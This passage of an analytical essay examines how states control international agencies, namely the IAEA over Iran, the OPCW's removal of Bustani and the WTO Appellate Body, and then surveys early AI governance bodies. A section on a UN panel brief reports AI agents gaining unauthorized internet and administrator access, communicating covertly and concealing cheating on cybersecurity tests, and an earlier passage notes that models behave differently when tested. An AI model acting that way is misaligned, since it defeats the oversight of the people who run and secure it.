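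A second war began in February 2026, and in June the United States and Iran reached an interim deal. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Grossi expected inspectors to visit under the deal. But Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow visits, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

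The Board can find a country in non-compliance and leave the Security Council out of it for a while. It took a separate vote to report Iran, on September 9, 2026. The main votes, which The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, UN Geneva (2025), ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026) and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) record, were:

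| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Censured Iran for not cooperating |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Demanded a full account of its enriched uranium |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

Russia and China voted against all four resolutions and lost each time. At the Security Council, either country can veto any measure against Iran, and the Arms Control Association considers action there unlikely. Both joined Iran in saying that the referral threatens what should be a technical matter. Support on the Board has grown a little, though its membership also changes each year.

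By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium. When the first war began, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. IAEA staff do not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

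The secretariat proposed "incremental steps" toward resuming inspections in its November report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the gap confused the victim with the aggressor, as Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports. The four Western governments say there is no technical obstacle to a visit.

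Brown's account explains why governments on every side still appeal to the agency's findings. But if authority means that others expect they must comply, the IAEA currently has little authority over Iran. The United States, one of the agency's principals, also made inspection harder. Until June 2025, inspectors could measure Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium. The bombing that month damaged the plants, gave Iran a reason to shut inspectors out, and left the United States with less reliable information about the material it feared most.

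### Copying the IAEA for AI

The IAEA inspects its most powerful members very lightly. The NPT allows the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to have nuclear weapons. Each country lets the IAEA inspect only the civil plants it has offered, and can withdraw them. These offers mainly reassured countries such as West Germany and Japan that safeguards would not put their industries at a disadvantage. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspections only of particular plants or materials.

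The nuclear-armed governments therefore give the IAEA power mostly over other countries. An AI authority would have to do its most important work in the United States and China, where companies train most of the leading models. These two states would be both its most powerful principals and its main subjects, and neither has accepted comparable oversight from the IAEA.

The United States and China would also gain less in return. Rost notes that countries accept safeguards in exchange for access to civil nuclear technology. That access was valuable to a country without a nuclear industry, but these two countries already have advanced AI. The authority could mainly offer them a check on each other.

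Suppose an authority with the IAEA's rules found that an American company had broken a limit on AI training. The staff could report it without a vote, and 18 of 35 board members could find the United States in breach. The United States could then veto any action by the Security Council. The finding would still be useful, because China and others would learn from it whether the limit was holding and could respond on their own. But if the United States and China each expected the other to respond to a finding by abandoning the limit, both would have strong reasons to restrict what inspectors could see from the start.

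The controls on IAEA inspectors would give the United States and China ways to do this. Each might reject every inspector from the other, leaving the authority to recruit from countries with fewer experts on the most advanced models. Confidentiality would also be harder, because a thief could copy a stolen model and use it, whereas someone who stole a description of a uranium plant would still have to build a bomb. And if inspectors depended on tips, the best informed source on each country would be its rival. Inspectors must therefore be able to test what governments give them, as the forged Niger documents show.

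Rost also doubts that the IAEA's technical methods would transfer. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being cleverer than the people they inspect. Tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the IAEA cannot prove the absence of a secret plant either, as Iraq and Iran show. Counting AI chips would also be closer to counting centrifuges than to judging a model's abilities. But physical quantities are a less reliable measure of danger for AI, because a bomb needs a known minimum of nuclear material, whereas better methods can produce the same AI abilities with less computing power.

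Timing could be an even bigger problem. According to Brown, the IAEA took about 40 years to become an authority, and even then the Board took 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in non-compliance. An AI company can train and release several new models in that time.

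## The OPCW and the WTO Appellate Body: how members punished their agents

Three years before the United States failed to stop ElBaradei's reappointment at the IAEA, it won a vote to remove the head of the OPCW, which oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants. It later disabled the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court for trade disputes, by repeatedly refusing to approve new judges, which did not require winning a vote.

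### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In 2000, a year early, the members renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005. In January 2002 the United States began trying to remove him.

*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) describes the official complaints against Bustani. The OPCW was carrying out only 55 percent of its planned inspections. The United States blamed his financial management, while he blamed an inadequate budget that the United States had imposed. American officials also said that he had tried to dismiss his Australian deputy and had threatened five countries with punitive inspections after they complained to him.

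Bustani says he was removed because he wanted Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war. John Bolton, the American official who ran the campaign against him, has ridiculed this explanation, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. But Bolton's former deputy, Avis Bohlen, told the Associated Press that the Iraq initiative made Bolton decide Bustani had to go. In the same report, published in the Sun Journal, another former official said that he and others in Bolton's bureau were already unhappy with how Bustani ran the organization. Both motives probably contributed. The American paper against Bustani listed his role in Iraq as a complaint, so the dispute is mainly about whether the war plans were behind that complaint.

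In March the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion received 17 votes to 5, with 18 abstentions, and failed because it needed two-thirds of all the Council's members, or 28 votes. The Acronym Institute wrongly describes it as carried. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, which dismissed Bustani on April 22 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists Brazil, China, Russia, Iran, Mexico, Cuba and Belarus as the opponents.

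The dismissal motion passed because the Conference requires only two-thirds of the votes cast for and against, and 48 of 55 were in favor. Under the Council's rule, it would have needed the votes of 97 of the OPCW's 145 members. The governments that abstained, including France, let the dismissal pass without having to support it.

The United States also applied financial pressure. It paid 22 percent of the budget and hinted that it would withhold its dues if Bustani stayed. Diplomats said it warned that Japan and others would do the same. The United States and Japan together paid almost half the budget, so some governments may have voted against Bustani to save the organization rather than because of his performance. The collective principal formally dismissed its agent, but one member won the vote by using its own leverage over the budget.

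The OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) records that its legal adviser had told members beforehand that they could not remove a director-general mid-term. Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision.

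The Administrative Tribunal disagreed in July 2003. Its *Judgment No. 2232* calls the independence of international officials "an essential guarantee" and the stated reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". It accepts that grave misconduct might justify removing the head of an organization, but only after a fair hearing before an impartial body. The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, plus 50,000 euros. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, had already held it for a year. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so the ruling cost the United States little.

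### Naming the users of chemical weapons

Until 2018, OPCW staff investigating an attack in Syria could report that someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. From 2015, a joint UN and OPCW team had the job of naming the attackers. In November 2017, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it (UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*).

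Britain and 30 other countries then took the matter to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference approved their proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) instructs the secretariat to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. It also lets the director-general help any member investigating an attack on its own territory to identify the attacker, but it gives the secretariat no power to punish anyone.

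Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame to a state. Other opponents agreed that the Convention did not allow the new work, and some wanted a formal amendment, as McLeish explains in *Chemical weapons*. A single member can block an amendment by voting against it, whereas an ordinary decision needs only a two-thirds majority. Supporters relied on the Conference's power to decide any question within the scope of the Convention. They could also cite a clause that requires inspectors to report information that might help identify where a weapon came from. That clause gives their reading some support, though reporting such information is a more limited task than identifying who was responsible for an attack.

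Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, also told Russian television that fewer than half of the members had supported the decision, according to TASS. He was right, since the 82 votes in favor came from about 42 percent of the 193 members. But only votes cast count under the rules, and Bustani's dismissal had passed with the support of just a third of the membership.

The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. HSToday reports that the Executive Council voted to condemn the attacks. In 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights. The majority that had lost in the Security Council thus got both an investigation and a penalty.

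### How Russia responded

Russia first tried to block funding for the new work. In October 2018 the budget received 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the 28 it needed. The full Conference passed it the next month by 99 votes to 27. Russia and China also asked for a working group to review the plans, but lost that vote by 82 to 30.

A year later Russia tried again to block the budget. Daily Sabah's *Russia fails to stop new Syria chemical weapons probe* (2019) reports that blocking it could have left the whole agency unable to operate. Russia lost support over time, and FDD (2024), an American think tank, counted only eight countries opposing the 2024–2025 budget in late 2023.

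Russia then withheld the part of its dues that would have gone to the investigation team, which any member can do without a vote, and said in December 2023 that it would continue (1lurer.am, 2023). This did not stop the team, which also received voluntary contributions from other governments. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Shulgin (2023) objects to funding the team from either members' dues or voluntary contributions.

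The budget dispute has since eased. In 2025 the Council agreed on a budget by consensus for the first time since 2018, according to *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025), from the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW. When the Conference adopted the budget, Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not force a vote.

Russia still objects on legal grounds, and its ambassador repeated in October 2025 that the OPCW has no right to identify attackers (TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025)). But Russia hasn't left the organization. It regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, and Kirill Fenin (2026) of the newspaper Izvestia reports that Russia hopes OPCW experts will visit in 2027. Russia apparently still sees some value in the OPCW's technical findings.

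In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to hack into the OPCW's networks. Accounts of this dispute often include the hacking attempt, but it came two months before the vote and so cannot have been a response to it.

Russia has also lost its place on the Executive Council. In November 2023 it failed to win a seat for the first time in the organization's history, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023) reports. It has stood every year since, with fewer votes each time:

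| Ballot | Votes for Russia | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 56 | Lost |
| November 2025 | 51 | Lost |
| November 2026 | 46 | Lost |

These figures come from Babel's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*, TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* and the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). Russia probably lost these elections more because of the war in Ukraine than because of the dispute over naming attackers. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributes the 2023 result to the invasion and to Russian violations of the Convention. Members have also argued over how to apply the election rules, and a working group could not agree on a recommendation, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

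Without a seat, Russia can still vote in the Conference, but it has no vote in the smaller body that oversees the secretariat from month to month.

### Reverse consensus at the WTO

Under the trade rules before 1995, a ruling in a dispute took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block it. When governments founded the WTO, they reversed the rule. A ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, which has never happened.

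Each case starts before a panel, usually of three people, and either side can appeal. The Appellate Body was meant to have seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. If the loser did not comply with the final ruling, the winner could ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Reverse consensus applied to that request too, so the process ran almost automatically from complaint to penalty.

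When deciding a case, the Appellate Body was nearly as free as the secretariat in the worked example under a unanimity rule. But the same treaty required ordinary consensus to appoint its members, who served four-year terms that could be renewed once. A single government could therefore block every appointment, even though it could not block a ruling.

### How one member stopped the Appellate Body

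The United States used this power gradually. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for the American judge, Jennifer Hillman. In 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing rulings that it thought went further than the disputes required. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all new appointments. Two of the last three judges finished their terms on December 10, 2019, leaving one judge, too few to hear a new appeal. The Biden administration continued the block.

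The US Trade Representative set out the American case against the judges in the *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Its procedural complaints were that the judges often missed their 90-day deadline and let colleagues whose terms had expired finish their cases. It also said that the judges exceeded their powers by reviewing facts when the treaty limited them to questions of law, giving opinions that were not needed to resolve disputes, and treating their earlier rulings as precedent. Above all, it accused them of creating obligations that governments had never accepted.

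The longest fight was over "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on goods that foreign companies sell too cheaply. Suppose the fair price of a product is 100, and a company sells half its exports at 80 and half at 120. The average price is 100, so the company is not underpricing overall. With zeroing, officials count the shortfall of 20 on the cheap sales but treat the expensive sales as 0 instead of −20. The average shortfall becomes 10, and they can charge a duty. The Appellate Body ruled against American zeroing many times. The United States replied that the treaty did not mention the practice and that it required panels to accept any permissible reading of its rules.

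Defenders of the judges answer most of these criticisms. Appeals had become longer and more complex, which made the 90-day deadline hard to meet. The practice of letting judges finish their cases dated from the 1990s, and members had long tolerated it. The treaty says that dispute settlement should provide "security and predictability", which is difficult if judges ignore their earlier rulings. It also requires judges to address every issue the parties raise, so some of the supposedly needless opinions answered questions that governments had asked. When the United States blocked Chang's reappointment, former Appellate Body members warned that tying reappointment to particular rulings would endanger the court's independence.

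Whether the judges' rulings were slack depends on which members' wishes count. Exporting countries were pleased with the zeroing rulings, and some governments that disliked other rulings still wanted the court to continue. In late 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that would have restated the 90-day limit, the ban on adding obligations and the rule that earlier decisions do not bind. Most members were ready to accept it. The United States refused, saying that the existing text was clear and that new wording would not help until members understood why the judges had ignored that text.

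The United States could not overturn the zeroing rulings alone, because the countries that had won would have objected, but it could veto appointments for as long as it liked. This helps explain the refusal. Some lawyers suggested that the other members appoint judges by majority vote, but governments did not try this, probably because it would have broken the WTO's habit of consensus and might have driven the United States out.

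### What other members built instead

Panels still hear disputes, but a panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case. Losing governments have thus regained the veto that reverse consensus had removed. Indonesia appealed in this way in 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

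In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It uses a clause in the WTO treaty that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration if both agree. The participants promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals instead of the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal, and their award binds the parties without a vote by WTO members, so the United States cannot block it.

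By mid-2025, after Britain joined, the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting the European Union and each of its countries separately, and more than half of world trade. The United States and India had not joined. Few cases had reached an award. Colombia largely lost one to the European Union in 2022, over duties on frozen fries. In another, in 2025, the arbitrators ruled partly for the European Union over Chinese court orders that stopped companies from pursuing patent cases abroad.

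The arrangement has had more effect than its small number of awards suggests, because a government that cannot escape a ruling by appealing to a body unable to hear the case has more reason to settle or accept the panel's decision. But the arrangement does not cover disputes with countries outside it. Its participants also choose the arbitrators by consensus, so one participant can still block appointments, as happened with the Appellate Body.

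### Are judges agents at all?

Some scholars think the ordinary tools of control should not apply to judges. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), Giandomenico Majone distinguishes agents, whom governments use to save time and effort, from trustees, whom they use to make a promise credible. A government that has promised low inflation may be tempted to print money before an election. It can make the promise credible by handing control to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does and whom it cannot easily dismiss. This reverses the ally principle, since the government benefits from choosing someone whose preferences differ from its own.

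Karen Alter applies the idea to courts in *Agents or Trustees?* (2008). States choose international judges for their professional reputation, give them authority to decide by their own judgment, and expect them to act for someone besides the governments that appointed them. Threats to cut a budget or refuse a second term should have little effect on rulings, because judges who gave in would lose the reputation that got them appointed. Governments that want different rulings have to argue about the law and whether the court is acting legitimately.

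The evidence from the Appellate Body is mixed on this point. Manfred Elsig and Mark Pollack found in *Agents, Trustees, and International Courts* (2014) that governments did not simply choose the most distinguished lawyers. The United States and the European Union in particular questioned candidates closely about their views, much as a principal screens an agent.

Once in office, though, the judges behaved as Alter would expect. If the American pressure was meant to produce friendlier rulings, it failed. A few months after the United States blocked Chang's reappointment in 2016, the judges ruled against it again over zeroing, in a case about South Korean washing machines, though they presumably knew that this could lose them their own second terms.

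The United States did end the Appellate Body's rulings altogether. The trustee argument explains why judges may resist a threat, but not why a government would refrain from carrying it out. Damage to its reputation for keeping agreements might deter a government, but it did not stop three American administrations in a row.

The WTO's members were the court's collective principal, and they never decided to close it. About 130 of them repeatedly asked to start filling the vacancies. The United States was able to revoke the authority they had all granted because the treaty let that authority expire unless every member agreed to renew it. So it isn't quite right to say, as a defender of principal-agent theory might, that a trustee is only an agent with unusually wide discretion and that the United States simply took the authority back.

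Bustani's case also fits the trustee view better in law than in practice. The Convention forbids the director-general to take instructions from any government, and the Administrative Tribunal held that members could not dismiss him at will. But the members had dismissed him, and he did not return to the post.

### A majority and a veto

The two organizations had opposite weaknesses. At the OPCW, a large enough majority can remove the director-general or give the staff a new task, and a government that loses the vote can take only weaker measures, such as withholding some of its dues. Russia opposed the investigation team for years without stopping it. But the same rule allowed the United States to have Bustani removed once it had gathered enough votes.

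For more than 20 years, the WTO's consensus requirement protected Appellate Body judges from any government they ruled against, and it seemed a stronger protection than the head of the OPCW had. But appointments also required consensus, so the United States could stop the Appellate Body without allies by blocking new judges, and nobody has been able to replace the old ones. Removing Bustani from the OPCW took a public campaign, two votes and a threat to the budget, but the organization had a new head three months later.

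The difference comes from what happens when members disagree. If the OPCW had needed consensus to choose its head, Russia could have left the post empty in retaliation for the 2018 decision. If WTO judges had stayed in office until members agreed on successors, the American veto would have kept the existing judges in place instead of removing them. The drawback of that rule is that any government that liked the sitting judges could keep them in office by blocking their replacements. If an AI authority used the WTO's appointment rule, either the United States or China could stop inspections by blocking new appointments and waiting for the current inspectors' contracts to run out.

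## What states have delegated on AI so far

No worldwide body can yet inspect an AI company or order it to stop a training run. The European Commission can enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, but it acts for 27 governments that had already delegated a great deal to it. By December 2026 governments had also set up three newer and much weaker arrangements: a scientific panel at the United Nations, a cooperation organization in Shanghai, and a dialogue between the United States and China with a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their terms differ a lot:

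| | UN scientific panel | Shanghai organization | US-China dialogue and channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 193 UN members, through the General Assembly | 38 founding members | Two governments |
| Who appoints | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Not public | Each government picks its own officials |
| How members vote | One vote each | Not public | No votes, so both must agree |
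| Who pays | The existing UN budget and voluntary donors | Not public | Each government pays its own costs |
| What the agent may do alone | Publish reports and write its own procedures | Not public | There is no agent |
| Who can reverse it | The Assembly can change the mandate | Not public | Either government can stop taking part |

### How governments chose the UN's experts

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which members adopted without a vote. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but military AI is outside their remit. Each year they publish a summary report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and present it at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also publish briefs on particular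 themes.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, ran an open call for candidates and gave the Assembly a list of 40 names for the 40 seats. Governments could accept or reject the list but not choose from a longer one. They accepted it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States had no veto over these appointments, although it has one over the appointment of the WTO's judges.

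During the negotiations, governments gained some influence over who sits on the Panel and reduced their own commitments. A July 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, allowed no more than two experts with the same affiliation. The final resolution also applies this limit to nationality and requires the Secretary-General to take due account of candidates from member states. The draft committed governments to negotiate a declaration on AI governance, but the final resolution provides only for consultations on shared priorities.

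The limit on nationality doesn't cap how many members can work for American companies. Four of the Panel's 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Since no more than two members can be American, at least two of these four must be citizens of other countries. The limit on affiliation applies to each company separately, so several companies can each have employees on the Panel. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't require a member with a conflict to stand aside.

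### A panel with almost no staff

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the Panel's independence from governments as contentious. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but it is consistent with the late addition about candidates from member states.

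Governments also wanted to limit the role of the UN's own staff. UN agencies that work on AI compete for shrinking donations. Oweke reports that they lobby governments to strengthen their mandates at one another's expense, and sometimes interpret the rules to suit themselves. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to do even this, so they relied on a working group drawn from many UN agencies.

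The Panel's founders gave it hardly any staff, which reduces the risk that staff will drift from members' wishes but also limits how much the Panel can do. The experts are spread around the world and meet mostly online, and most of them do not know UN procedure. They depend on staff whose time the UN must fund from existing budgets. Governments, companies and foundations may donate extra money, which the UN must disclose. Disclosure makes it easier to notice if donors steer the work, as they have at the WHO, but does not prevent them from doing so.

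The resolution also leaves out the Panel's rules of procedure. Oweke compares the Panel with the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and a similar body for biodiversity. In both, a plenary of all member states sets the rules. Governments also help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries written for policymakers. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, partly for this reason. The AI Panel has no plenary, and its co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have to write the rules with up to three vice-chairs.

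Oweke attributes this freedom to disagreement among governments, which could not settle on detailed principles for the Panel and so passed a vague resolution. This fits the earlier worked example, in which rivalry between states gives an agent more freedom but makes them grant it less power. The Panel can publish without any government's approval, but its publications are not binding. Governments probably would not have accepted this independence if they were.

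Member states keep some control over the Panel. The co-chairs report to the Assembly once or twice a year and hear governments' views. The Assembly can also reconsider the Panel's mandate in its 2027–28 session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the wider agreement on technology from which the Panel came. A majority that disliked the Panel's work could narrow its task then, but could not take back a report that people had already read.

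### The brief on AI agents

On September 21, 2026, the Panel published its first thematic brief, which covered AI agents. These are programs that carry out tasks for a user, not agents in the principal-agent sense. Between May and July, AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) summarizes findings that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool not meant for communication between them. The agents gained unauthorized access to the internet and to administrator accounts, and concealed attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Their activity also reached an OpenAI research cluster.

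The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its larger worry was that current training methods can produce AI agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were now present in a real system. The brief also reviews practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, warned that these might not be enough as AI agents become more capable.

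The Panel used its freedom to choose a subject that was embarrassing for a leading American company, name the company, and publish about two months after the incident, while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. If governments had needed to approve the text, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, the United States could have argued over every sentence about OpenAI. But publishing quickly has a drawback. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

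It is less clear whether the Panel stayed within its mandate. Its job under the resolution is to assess existing research, and a brief about one company's recent accident is closer to an investigation. The UN's news service also presented the brief as a call for stronger safeguards, which sounds like a policy recommendation. But the resolution allows the Panel to decide which thematic briefs are necessary, and this one connects the accident to wider research on misalignment and control. The brief therefore looks more like a bold use of discretion than slippage. Objections from many governments at the 2027–28 review would be some evidence against this reading.

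The Panel's main weakness is that it has no right to obtain information. The resolution does not let it demand OpenAI's records or inspect its data centers the way IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants. It has to rely on what companies, governments and outside researchers disclose. A company that regretted the publicity after disclosing one accident could disclose less about the next.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

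China proposed a separate organization in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Most of the others were African or Asian. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31 (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The United States has not joined.

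China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organization had 38 founding members. Xinhua reported on November 9 that Guo also said China would keep working to get the organization running, so it was not yet fully operating.

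The agreement covers the organization's purposes, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to a Chinese statement that the business news outlet Yicai published in July. But the statement does not give the rules themselves, and the full text was still not public in early December. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members decide by majority or consensus, who chooses the head of the secretariat, or how much each member pays. This makes it hard to say even who the staff's principal is.

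In the same statement, China says the organization will offer training, joint research and technical cooperation, match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role in AI governance. China also promises that membership will not place "unnecessary constraints" on any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. By this description, the members have delegated the job of providing services and perhaps some diplomatic coordination, but no power to regulate AI.

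Membership therefore requires very little of a government and may bring it cheap technology and training, so the number of founding members, 38, is weak evidence of support for China's views on how to govern AI. Basu argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), written two months before the signing, that developing countries had not endorsed China's diplomatic program even when they used Chinese products. Many of them also want to keep working with the United States and Europe, and the agreement apparently lets them.

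China could still have a lot of influence because it proposed the organization, hosts the headquarters and has far more AI technology to offer than most other members. The Chinese statement promises "sovereign equality", which might mean one vote per country. Even with equal votes, the organization could still depend on China if China paid most of the budget, like the largest payer in the earlier worked example.

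Most outside analysts expect China to use the organization to gather support. Basu thinks it will probably build agreement among members first and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Veronika Blablová, an expert contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), expects it to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN, but for now sees it mainly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 warns that training officials and setting technical standards can gradually spread China's state-centered approach, but calls its leadership so far "more aspirational than impactful".

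These forecasts depend partly on Chinese companies. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's diplomacy would have little effect without capable, inexpensive models that anyone can download. It also mentions reports that Chinese agencies have discussed whether to stop foreign users from downloading some models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Restricting those downloads would protect China's technology but leave it with less to offer the other members.

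A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that China plans to recruit many more members, mostly from developing countries. If members really have equal votes, expansion might make the organization harder for China to steer, because a larger group would be more likely to contain a majority with other priorities. If decisions need consensus, every member, including China, would have a veto however many countries joined. The unpublished decision rules will therefore matter more as membership grows.

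### A channel without an agent

The United States and China have also held direct talks on AI. At a 2023 summit in San Francisco, their presidents agreed to government talks on the subject, and officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments again agreed to hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported.

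Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, described their summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. That night the White House published a fact sheet on what the leaders had agreed. It announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet next by November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

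The public terms contain little detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would lead either side to use the channel, or what they would tell each other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. We do not know, for example, whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified.

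This arrangement has no agent, so it has no agency losses. Neither country has to trust a foreign director-general, let inspectors see its companies' models, or worry that the other will block appointments, and either can leave without asking anyone. That probably explains why it was easier to agree on than an organization would have been. But each government has to rely on its rival's account of what has gone wrong.

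Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China had a serious AI incident last month. If China reports half of its serious incidents and never sends a false alert, a month of silence should lower the American estimate only to about 5 percent. If independent inspectors would report 90 percent of incidents, their silence would lower it to about 1 percent. The United States would therefore learn little from China's silence, but it could easily believe an alert, since governments rarely invent embarrassing failures of their own.

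The channel also depends on companies, because a government cannot warn its rival about an accident it has not heard of, and a company may be slow to notice one or reluctant to admit it. Requiring companies to report incidents to their own government would make the channel more useful without any change to its terms.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. On November 10, Bessent said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A fuller version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

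Trump and Xi met on November 19 and discussed AI. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is much less clear whether the formal dialogue met. On November 23, Brookings held an event on how the two countries were moving forward, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). A caption in Gilad Abiri's November 24 article for the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for November. No public report of a separate formal round had appeared by early December, though officials may have met privately or may count the Shenzhen talks as that round.

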